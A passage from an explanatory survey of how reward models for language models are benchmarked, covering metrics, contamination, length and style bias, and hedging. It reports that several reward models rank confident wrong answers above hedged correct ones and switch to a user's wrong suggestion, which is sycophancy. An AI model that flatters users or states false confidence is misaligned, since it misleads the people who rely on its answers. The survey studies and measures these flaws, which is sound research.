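F1 has no fixed chance level, since it depends on how common each verdict is. With 74.6% of constraints followed, a coin flip gets about 0.60 for followed constraints and 0.34 for violated ones. A judge that always says "followed" gets 0.85 and 0. So an F1 of 0.85 for followed constraints, which looks impressive, requires no skill at all. Qwen-3-8B, a small general language model, scored 0.85 for followed constraints and only 0.28 for violated ones. (Wen and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each example, so these baselines are approximate.)

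Reward models that only output a number can't take this test, because they give no verdict on individual constraints.

### Score margins and directional log-odds

All the metrics so far ignore how far apart the scores are, except for the second criterion in the Ties domain. The score margin keeps this information:

score margin = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

A model with no preference has an average margin of 0. The average margin can conflict with accuracy. If a model scores the better response 0.1 higher in three pairs and 1 lower in a fourth, its accuracy is 75%, but its average margin is −0.175.

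Margins are useful for comparing one model's confidence across types of prompt, but not for comparing models with each other, because multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger without changing any rankings. Bradley–Terry training allows margins to be interpreted as predicted probabilities, but many reward models use other training objectives, and the predicted probabilities may be inaccurate.

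Ghazaryan and Dönmez had reward models score sentences about various occupations, changing only the gender of a pronoun. The average absolute difference in score per occupation was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. The first figure is more than 10,000 times the second, but most of that ratio reflects the models' different scales, so we can't use it to tell which model is more biased.

For cross-model comparisons of this kind, Ghazaryan and Dönmez use directional log-odds, which depend only on which score is higher:

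directional log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

When pairs have no correct answer, a benchmark can measure which way a model leans with the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in which the model prefers version A to version B. A value of 0 means no overall lean, a positive value favours A and a negative value favours B. In a comparison of female (A) and male (B) pronouns, one Skywork model scored −1.012 on 240 pairs, which means it preferred the female version in 64 pairs (27%) and the male version in 176.

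### How much chance affects a score

A benchmark contains only a sample of possible prompts, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), and a 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that.

Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts. If a reward model scores 66% on them, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 160), or 3.7 points, and the margin of error is about 7 points. The model's accuracy on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 73%. If a model scores 80% on the 475 Factuality prompts, the margin of error is under 4 points.

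The overall average is more stable. For the leading Skywork model, its margin of error is about 2 points if we treat each Ties prompt as pass or fail. That margin is still too wide to separate the third-, fourth- and fifth-placed models, whose averages are 80.5, 80.0 and 79.5.

When two models take the same test, a comparison can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose model A alone is right on 20 of the 160 prompts and model B alone is right on 10. A leads by 6.3 points, but the margin of error on that lead is about 6.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Calculating this margin requires the results for each prompt, which a leaderboard of averages doesn't provide.

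Some metrics have no simple error formula. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used bootstrapping for their bias measures. They drew 10,000 new samples from their test pairs, allowing repeats, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of results. In the religious stereotypes category, which had only 78 pairs, all five models they studied in detail leaned away from the stereotype, but the range excluded zero for only one.

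These margins account only for the choice of prompts, not for labeling errors, which more prompts of the same kind would not remove.

### Probing a reward model's internal representation

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different kind of benchmark, MRMBench, which tests whether a reward model's internal state contains information about six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

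Wang and colleagues probe a scalar reward model by freezing it and replacing its final scoring layer with a small classifier. The classifier takes the same input as that layer did, a long list of numbers called the model's internal representation. They train one classifier for each dimension, such as helpfulness, on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers, then test it on about 1,000 new ones. For five of the dimensions, the labels come from the human ratings in HelpSteer. The easy version of the helpfulness test counts ratings of 0 to 2 as unhelpful and 3 or 4 as helpful. The hard version has three classes.

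A high probe result means that the information is present, but not that the reward model uses it. For example, a representation might have only two numbers, one for correctness and one for verbosity. If the final layer gives correctness a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of 0, the length of an answer has no effect on its score, but a probe could still read verbosity perfectly from the second number. A probe also can't show the direction of a preference, since a model that rewards long answers and one that penalises them both need to represent length. Scoring pairs of answers tests what the model prefers, which is what matters in best-of-N sampling or RLHF.

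The results also need to be compared with baselines. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best reward model on the easy version, averaged 79.6% accuracy. A baseline built on the same language model reached 75.2%, so most of that accuracy could be reached without GPM's particular training. On complexity, five reward models of different sizes and families all scored exactly 90.9%. Most likely, about 91% of the test answers belong to one class and the classifiers chose that class every time. Wang and colleagues merged rating levels partly to balance the classes, but this doesn't seem to have worked for complexity.

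They also propose a way to find which dimensions a reward model relies on when it scores a particular answer. They group the representations of labelled answers into clusters for each dimension, then measure how close the representation of the answer in question is to the centre of each cluster. They take a shorter distance as a sign that the model relies more on that dimension. But closeness only shows that the answer resembles others in the cluster. To show that the score depends on the dimension, one would have to change the answer along that dimension and see if the score changed.

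### Contamination

A benchmark score is too high if the model learned from the test material during training, a problem known as contamination. This can happen unintentionally, as it did with the original RewardBench.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 81,973 preference pairs from public datasets, and it reached the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Of those pairs, 27,785 came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts a language model had written. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation, which it fills in with a plausible user request. Lambert searched the Skywork data and found many runs of seven or more words that also appear in RewardBench, though one would expect model-written prompts to be new. The subset counts in his online note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, add up to 673 of RewardBench's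 2,985 prompts, including 530 in maths and code.

Lambert thinks the most likely explanation is that Meta trained its Llama model on some of these prompts and the model then reproduced them. Some matches are copies of long, distinctive requests. Others may only share a phrase, since two coding questions can easily have seven words in a row in common. The Magpie pairs also had their own answers, which Llama wrote and ArmoRM labelled, so the overlapping prompts alone did not reveal which RewardBench answers were the chosen ones.

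Skywork later removed 4,957 overlapping pairs, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez note, and trained new versions. On RewardBench 2, the larger Skywork model scored 75.8 before the cleanup and 75.3 after it. The removed pairs evidently did little for its performance on new prompts. These figures don't measure how much the pairs had raised its score on the old benchmark.

Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its prompts, for example by choosing the training data that gives the best score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other groups' published models than for models they trained themselves. They suggest that some of the published models were specialised to the first version.

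Searching for shared phrases misses paraphrased prompts and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Outsiders also can't run such a search when the training data is secret. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) tried an indirect test on Skywork's second generation of models, whose training data is not public. Some questions in the JudgeBench benchmark include an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which answer is correct.

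| Skywork model | Drop in points | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B v2, trained on 40 million pairs | 13.6 | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v2 | 4.6 | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 8B v2 | 5.9 | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 5.8 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.1 | 5.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |

The model trained on the most data lost its lead and fell below its sibling model. This suggests it had learned something specific to the format of these questions, though Zhilin Wang does not consider the result proof of contamination. The test has only 154 questions, so the 13.6-point drop is a net loss of 21 correct answers. Every model lost some accuracy, so the repeated letters probably also helped in a more ordinary way. The version in the second row, which had the smallest drop, leads RewardBench 2.

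Malik and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by using unpublished prompts. They also checked that none of their prompts overlapped with 20 common tests of language models, since shared prompts could make a benchmark seem better at predicting later performance than it is. In the longer term, Zhilin Wang suggests keeping some test data private. RewardBench 2's data has been public since June 2025, so developers of newer reward models could have trained on it, deliberately or by accident.

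## Results on helpfulness

Researchers test whether a reward model favours helpful answers by comparing its choices with people's votes, with ratings of how well each answer meets certain criteria, or with labels on pairs in which one answer has a deliberate fault. On some of the deliberate-fault tests, the leading models pick the answer without the fault more than 95% of the time, but they match only about 70% of people's votes.

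Researchers also disagree about what belongs under helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) includes RewardBench's maths and code tasks as well as its chat tasks. The results below mostly concern open-ended requests.

### Off-topic answers, from Chat Hard to Focus

The original RewardBench has two chat sections. Most of the 358 pairs in the Chat section match a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca-7B's. The section was easy even in 2024, when Lambert and colleagues reported a top score of 99.4% and scores above 90% for 18 of their 20 leading models.

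Chat Hard has 456 pairs, and about 70% of them come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, which was designed to fool LLM judges. In the largest adversarial subset, the rejected answer responds to a slightly different prompt but is written in much the same style as the chosen answer. Starling-RM-34B scored 91.0% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 31.3% on this subset, well below chance. It apparently rewarded good writing whether or not it answered the question. ArmoRM had the highest score on Chat Hard as a whole, at 76.8%.

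The Focus domain of RewardBench 2 uses the same idea. Chance is 25%, and ten of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list score above 95%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores highest, at 98.4%. General language models used as judges score lower, with Claude Opus 4 at 86.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.5%.

Training data seems to explain much of this success. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same eight-billion-parameter base with two sets of preference pairs. The model trained on Skywork's first public dataset scored 93.7% on Focus. The one trained on a larger, general-purpose dataset scored 71.3%, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on that same dataset scored 63.2%. A high Focus score is good evidence that a reward model can detect when an answer has drifted off the question, but little evidence of which of two on-topic answers it would favour.

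### How RewardBench became saturated

By mid-2025, many open reward models scored above 90% overall on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the RewardBench scores of 31 of the best models with their scores on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the top of the leaderboard was less varied than it seemed.

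In their results, a large lead on RewardBench does not always carry over to other benchmarks. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0 on RewardBench, and a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters scores 85.2. On the other six benchmarks in the comparison, the small model averages 68.6 and the large one 67.0.

Malik and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 across 17 reward models they trained themselves. Those models varied more in quality, so RewardBench can probably still separate a poor reward model from a decent one, but it's a bad guide to which leading model is best.

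### Agreement with ratings

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that the main weakness of earlier tests was their narrow range of tasks. People may want a short answer when they ask for a summary but not when they ask for a story. RMB therefore divides helpfulness into 37 scenarios, with 2,134 prompts mainly from real chatbot users. Fourteen language models wrote the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then rated every answer on a five-point scale for how well it had them. The team paired only answers whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points, which excluded the easiest comparisons.

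Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the helpfulness half, with 83.8% of pairs correct. It picked the best answer from a longer list 70.5% of the time. The best dedicated reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, was close behind, with 81.8% of pairs and 67.9% of lists correct.

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4. When three people judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's helpfulness labels 75.4% of the time, less often than the leading models did. Part of the difference may come from individual annotators' mistakes. But language models may also share preferences that people don't have, so a score of 84% on RMB does not mean that people would agree with 84% of the model's choices.

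*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for much longer answers, averaging around 3,000 tokens. It covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. For all parts except reasoning, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and rated the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen answer beat each of three rejected ones.

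The top three models score almost the same: Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B (74.9), GPT-4.1 (74.6) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4). However, the judges' scores depend heavily on the method. GPT-4.1 scores 74.6 when it sees all the answers together and picks one, but only 53.1 when it rates each answer separately. The separate-rating score is lower partly because Huang and colleagues count every tied rating as a failure, whereas RewardBench 2 gives partial credit.

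The breakdown by task needs some caution. Both second-generation Skywork models in the results score above 85% on question answering, where no other listed model reaches 62%. On retrieved documents they score below 58%, while most of the others exceed 65%. These models may really be different, or someone may have swapped their scores for the two tasks.

### Agreement with people's votes

LMArena's Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) includes the largest of these vote-based tests. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues took 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. The 20 chat models compared were all popular and performed well on the site, so many pairs contain two decent answers.

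In the original results, the best dedicated reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of votes, excluding ties. A group of LLM judges reached 68.6%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B later scored 70.6%. With this many pairs, the margin of error is less than one point, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the progress on off-topic answers.

### Scores of some widely tested models

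The table combines results from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues. A dash means their main results do not include the model.

| Model | RewardBench | RMB | PPE votes | Focus | Long-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 96.4 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 93.0 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 96.0 | 74.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 90.3 | 72.7 |
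| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 73.8 | 67.7 | – | 60.9 |

The columns can't be compared with each other because they have different chance levels. The RewardBench and RMB columns show overall scores, which also include safety. The newer Skywork models lead every column except RewardBench. Their three-billion-parameter version beats INF-ORM, which is more than 20 times its size, on the other four tests.

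Researchers were still using most of these benchmarks in late 2026. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) reports results on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB and RM-Bench. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) also uses RewardBench 2, but splits each set of four answers into three pairs and reports pairwise accuracy, so its figures will look better than leaderboard scores for the same model. There are also new benchmarks for particular kinds of text, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) for research reports.

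### How Skywork trained its second generation

Skywork's developers attribute their results mainly to better data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, then kept 26 million after a two-stage selection process.

The first stage combines human and machine labels. Annotators check a small set of pairs by hand, using a search engine for factual claims and running any code. They can consult a language model, but they have to make the final decision themselves. The developers test the current reward model on these pairs and look for unchecked pairs that resemble the ones it finds difficult. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs they retrieve is at most

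k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

For each pair that the reward model gets wrong, the developers add up to eight similar pairs. They add four for a pair it gets right with a probability of 0.6, and one for a pair it gets right with a probability of 0.95. Several language models label the new pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples in their prompt, and the developers combine the labels. They then train the reward model on the enlarged dataset and repeat the process. Eight rounds produced about one million pairs.

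The second stage uses no human labour. The reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs sort through the remaining millions of pairs. A pair stays in the dataset without a new label if the reward model is confident enough about it, and language models do any further labelling. The final training uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

The developers' own experiments suggest that careful selection of the training data mattered as well as its quantity. Outsiders can't easily check this because the data is not public.

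### Why near-perfect Focus scores coexist with 70% on votes

Almost any careful reader would pick the same answer to a Focus prompt, so a perfect score is possible in principle. Each PPE pair is labeled by one person's vote, and both answers may be good, so another user might have voted the other way.

This disagreement limits how well any model can do. Suppose that two voters would agree on 65% of pairs (an invented figure, since PPE has one vote per pair). If each voter picks the more popular answer with probability q, two voters agree with probability

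q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.65 gives a q of about 0.77, so a model that always picked the more popular answer would match about 77% of votes. If all pairs are equally divisive, a score of 70.6% is about three quarters of the way from chance to that ceiling. The ceiling would be lower if some pairs were more divisive than others.

PPE's own results support the idea that much of the gap is noise. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, slightly better than guessing. But when Frick and colleagues used its choices to rank the 20 chat models, the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the one from people's votes. Over thousands of comparisons, individual quirks largely cancel out, leaving a fairly accurate picture of which chat models people like.

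Some of the remaining disagreement is a matter of taste, which a single score per answer can't capture. If half of users want a brief reply and half want a thorough one, no fixed ranking will satisfy both. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that RMB and RewardBench 2 mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training and neglect differences between users.

### Length and formatting as a rival explanation

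A reward model can also score well on helpfulness by favouring long or neatly formatted answers. Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours the longer answer. It agreed with 59.8% of votes, beating five of the real reward models, including NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Length alone therefore scores 9.8 points above chance, compared with 20.6 for the best model in the table above. Vote accuracy can't rule out that the leading models rely on length, though this result doesn't prove that they do. The baseline was much worse at ranking the chat models, with a correlation of 0.34, so people's overall preferences clearly involve more than length.

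Frick and colleagues also report results for pairs in which the shorter answer won. Starling-RM-34B fell from 62.9% overall to 39.2% on these pairs, and Athene-RM-70B fell from 66.6% to 55.8%. The comparison is a little unfair, because even a model that made sensible use of length would do worse on pairs where the longer answer lost. Nemotron had the highest score on these pairs, 62.7%, despite its low score overall. Avoiding a preference for length may therefore reduce a model's agreement with voters.

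*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a cleaner test because it varies style and content separately, across chat, code, maths and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote correct answers to serve as the chosen ones, then inserted factual errors to produce the rejected ones, and people checked both. GPT-4o also produced three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The benchmark compares every chosen version with every rejected version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

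In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a short, correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

The nine comparisons fall into three groups. In the easy group the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal group the styles match, and in the hard group the rejected answer is more elaborate. The first row below shows the scores a model would get if it ranked answers by style alone.

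| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only (hypothetical) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The first-generation Skywork model had the best average in 2024, but it scored slightly below chance in the hard group, where the wrong answer looks better. Nemotron has nearly the same average but a much weaker preference for style. SOLAR, a chat model that also serves as a reward model, does best when the correct answer is the plainer one. Averages hide these differences because a model that prefers style tends to lose in the hard group what it gains in the easy group, where the correct answer looks better.

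Newer models have improved. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 82.6 on RM-Bench. Its predecessor scored 46.6 on hard comparisons, and a model with that score could average at most 82.2 even with perfect scores in the other two groups, so the new model must do better on hard comparisons. Some newer reward models have the opposite problem and penalise correct long answers.

Defenders of these benchmarks reply that longer answers are sometimes more helpful. In Long-form RewardBench, the chosen answers to the question-answering prompts average 1,463 tokens and the rejected ones 1,013. Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily show a bias, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer answers often contain more useful information. That is plausible when someone has asked for a report. But the labels come from language models, which may give too much credit for detail,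 so the difference in length could reflect either more helpful answers or a bias in the labels.

On PPE's questions with checkable answers, the length baseline was right only 46% of the time, so length was no sign of correctness there. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, every rejected answer contains an error, so a reward model that prefers one for its style is making a mistake. When two answers are both correct, preferring the more detailed one may be reasonable, since it may be more useful. RM-Bench therefore shows that style can outweigh accuracy in many reward models, but not how much credit detail deserves when accuracy is equal.

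In a separate test with 7,200 pairs, Huang and colleagues removed most of the effect of length differences within pairs by inserting false or harmful passages into one copy of a long answer and similar but sound passages at the same places in the other. GPT-4o became less accurate as the answers grew from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. An older Skywork classifier handled long answers well but was better at catching errors near the end of an answer than near the beginning.

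## Results on truthfulness and honesty

The best reward models pick the accurate answer out of four about 85% of the time. But when researchers change only how confident an answer sounds, some of the same models almost always score the confident version higher, even when the answer is wrong.

### Factuality scores

RewardBench 2 tests truthfulness with the 475 prompts of its Factuality domain, for which two language models had to agree on the labels. Malik and colleagues report the following scores, where guessing would get 25%:

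| Model | Type | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 87.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 81.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 74.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Judge | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 67.4 |

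LMUnit, from Contextual AI, has the highest score, 2.6 points ahead of the Skywork model. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter classifier, may be as good at this as LMUnit, a judge nine times its size. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader in maths, is well behind.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was one of the two models that labelled the answers, but as a judge it picks the answer labelled accurate for only 73.3% of prompts. The benchmark's judging prompt is probably more general than the labelling prompt, which concerned only accuracy. If so, a judge's Factuality score depends on its instructions as well as its knowledge.

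Every Factuality prompt tests whether a reward model scores accurate content above inaccurate content. A model could get all 475 prompts right and still penalise every answer that expresses uncertainty, so measuring honesty requires a different test.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five published reward models on about 27,000 questions with known answers. Three are second-generation Skywork models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which led the work on RewardBench 2, and the fifth is an older model from 2023 built on the small language model DeBERTa. The questions came from MMLU (academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BIG-bench (a mixture of tasks).

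Each answer had a plain version, "The answer is X", and a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank them in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and confident

UltraFeedback's honesty ratings follow the same order. The table gives unweighted averages over the four question sets. A model with no preference would score 50% in the first two columns.

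| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to plain wrong answer | Prefers hedged correct answer to plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

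All five models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones on average. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the only exception was the Ai2 model on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper prints this as 22.6%, but it is the mean of the point losses in the last column.) The Skywork Llama model, which leads RewardBench 2, fell from about 73% to 46%, so it scored the wrong answer above the hedged correct one slightly more than half the time. DeBERTa lost the least, but its accuracy on unhedged answers was already at chance.

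Mistaking wrong answers for correct ones can't explain most of a reward model's preference for the plain version of a wrong answer. The Skywork Llama model scored the wrong answer above the correct one only about 27% of the time when both were plain, yet it preferred the plain version of the wrong answer about 95% of the time. Whether the model could answer the question also made little difference. It preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions it got right and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong.

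Fein and colleagues also added a low, medium or high confidence label to correct answers and noted which version each model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence mainly on questions it can answer itself. The correlation between the preferred confidence level and the model's correctness was 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.18 for the larger Qwen3 model and almost exactly 0 for DeBERTa.

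### Earlier evidence of a preference for confidence

Two groups had found this bias in 2024. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the same DeBERTa model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements got an average reward of 4.03, statements with a strengthener such as "I'm certain" got 0.82, and statements expressing doubt got −1.86. Expressing certainty therefore lowered the reward, though less than expressing doubt did.

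The model's preference data showed a weaker version of this pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of each answer they took from RewardBench, adding a confidence score of 0 to 3 to one and 7 to 10 to the other. ArmoRM and a DPO-trained chat model consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when RewardBench labels the answer as rejected.

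Their remedy was to train an existing reward model further on four copies of each preference pair's answers, with this loss:

loss = −log P(chosen with high confidence over chosen with low confidence) − log P(rejected with low confidence over rejected with high confidence)

The retrained reward model learned to prefer low confidence on rejected answers. Leng and colleagues then used it to train a Llama model. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The method treats rejected answers as wrong, which is reasonable for maths but less so for pairs in which both answers are sound.

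### The case for direct answers

Users may have good reason to prefer direct answers, since a chatbot that prefaces every correct fact with "I'm not entirely sure" is tiresome. If so, a penalty for hedging would accurately reflect their preferences. The ideal order above already allows for this by ranking the plain correct answer first.

The objection is weaker for answers that may be wrong, because people rely on answers that aren't hedged. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a chatbot's reply, and let them choose between relying on the chatbot and looking the answer up. Participants relied on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time when it made a plain statement, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

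In a second task, participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who always relied on the chatbot would average 0 points per question, while someone who could tell from its wording which answers to trust would average 0.5. When the wording was a reliable guide, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident errors among the first 20 answers. They made the right choice in 76% of the first 20 rounds and 86% of the next 30, even though the wording was reliable again by then. A third group, which saw five needlessly hedged correct answers instead, did worse at first, at 66%, but then recovered to 98%.

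Hedges help only if they are more common on wrong answers than on correct ones. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, every answer appeared both with and without the same hedge, so the hedge carried no information about whether the answer was correct. A reward model could reasonably ignore such a phrase or lower the score slightly for the unnecessary words. But that doesn't justify scoring a confident error above a hedged correct answer, which the Skywork Llama model did in more than half of cases.

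### Removing one internal direction

Fein and colleagues tried to repair the models without retraining them. The team averaged each model's internal state at the last token over many hedged answers and over the plain versions of the same answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted it from the state for each new answer before scoring:

new state = old state − α × (amount of the direction in the old state) × direction

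Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely. As a toy example, suppose the state has two numbers, one for correctness and one for hedging, and the scoring layer gives them weights of 1 and −2. A hedged correct answer (1, 1) scores −1, below a plain wrong answer (0, 0), which scores 0. With the hedging number removed, the correct answer scores 1 and ranks first. In a real model the direction may also carry useful information, so the team had to check for side effects.

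The repair almost eliminated the average loss of 22.6 points from hedging, and no model still lost more than 1.8 points. The Skywork Llama model's preferences also began to reflect whether it could answer the question. It now preferred the plain version of the correct answer 65% of the time on MMLU questions it could answer and 34% of the time on those it couldn't. The hedging penalty had evidently been masking information already in the model.

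For stated confidence levels, removing the relevant directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen3 model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model. The directions in the Skywork model apparently contained some information about correctness.

Length bias could also be partly repaired. For each GSM8K problem, the team paired a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average), then replaced the correct solution with a wordier version of about 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution.

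| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and preferred the longer text. The four newer models were biased toward shorter text, and the Ai2 model lost 25 points when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. The repair recovered most of the loss for three of these models but made no statistically significant difference for the Skywork Llama model.

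Length probably matters less in practice than in these pairs. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions from a small Llama model, the length repair raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

All five models also favoured answers based on their position in a list of options. The Skywork Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, and removing a direction reduced the gap only to 19 points.

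The hedging repair had almost no effect on RewardBench 2 scores. By the team's calculation, the Skywork Llama model scored 89.4% before the repair and 89.3% after it, and the scores of the three other recent models changed by at most 0.6 points. RewardBench 2 therefore gives nearly the same score to a reward model whether or not it heavily penalises doubt. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB, PPE and MRMBench all lack a separate honesty score. Some of them cover correctness, but developers need a separate test to find out whether a reward model favours well-judged confidence.

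### Sycophancy in reward models

Sycophancy is a failure of honesty in which models tend to agree with or flatter users even when this makes their answers less accurate. The same answer can be sycophantic towards one user and not another, depending on the prompt.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is X" to the user's question. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so ignorance could not explain a switch to the user's wrong answer. The larger Skywork Qwen3 model switched 24% of the time, the Skywork Llama model 31%, the smaller Qwen3 model 43%, the Ai2 model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. The Ai2 model also agreed most often with correct suggestions, at 99.6%, so much of its apparent accuracy may just be deference to the user.

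Removing a single direction did not solve this problem. On BIG-bench, it cut the larger Qwen3 model's agreement with errors from 36.5% to 16.0%, but on questions the model couldn't answer on its own, it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. The team then trained simple classifiers to tell from the models' internal states whether an answer agreed with a true suggestion or a false one, with results ranging from chance to moderately good. The models seem to represent agreement more clearly than whether the agreement is warranted, so a simple fix reduces both warranted and unwarranted agreement.

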